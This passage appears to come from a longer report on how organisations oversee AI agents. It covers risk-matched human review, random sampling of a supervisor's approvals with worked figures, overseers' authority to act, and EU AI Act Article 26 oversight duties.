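Much of what agents do has no formal statement to check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that automatic checking of individual steps works best in mathematics, where a step often has an answer to check it against. Open-ended work often has no such answer. According to the survey, it is too early to rank step checking, debate and related methods for agents in practical use.

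### Who should check what

Experts' time is limited, so an organisation must choose what they check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People might approve some actions one by one and review others in batches. The gym manager could check door codes and visitor forecasts alone, while a structural engineer reviews every ceiling plan. Billing falls in between, because a wrong bill is easy to refund but may be hard to notice.

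The Consensus also suggests relaxing the checks as an agent proves reliable. A novice's own records are a poor basis for this, since novices record work with silent defects as successful. An expert could get better evidence by reviewing a random sample of the work.

The supervisor in the first section approves 870 of 1,000 outputs, including 60 flawed ones. An expert who rechecks one approval in ten will see about 87 outputs, six of them flawed. Even if the expert finds all six, 54 flawed outputs will get through. The recheck is more valuable as a way to teach the supervisor. If the expert explains which sign the supervisor missed in each case, and this raises the supervisor's catch rate from 40% to 80%, the number of flawed approvals in the next 1,000 outputs will fall from 60 to 20.

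The sample has to be random, because a manager who sends on only the work they feel unsure about will hold back the errors they haven't noticed. The sample should also include some rejected work, because otherwise nobody will find out how often the manager rejects sound programs.

Catching an error also achieves little if the person who catches it can't act on it. A novice who notices a wrong bill, for example, needs the authority to stop it from going out. Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight depends, among other things, on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and what ways to intervene are available.

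The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, so the rule could apply if the gym used AI to choose staff, but it wouldn't normally apply to the billing program. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duty to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so employers may need to check the current text for the date.

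The Act doesn't specify how to measure an overseer's competence. An employer could plant known errors among sound work, as the experimenters did, and count how many errors the overseer catches and how much sound work they reject.
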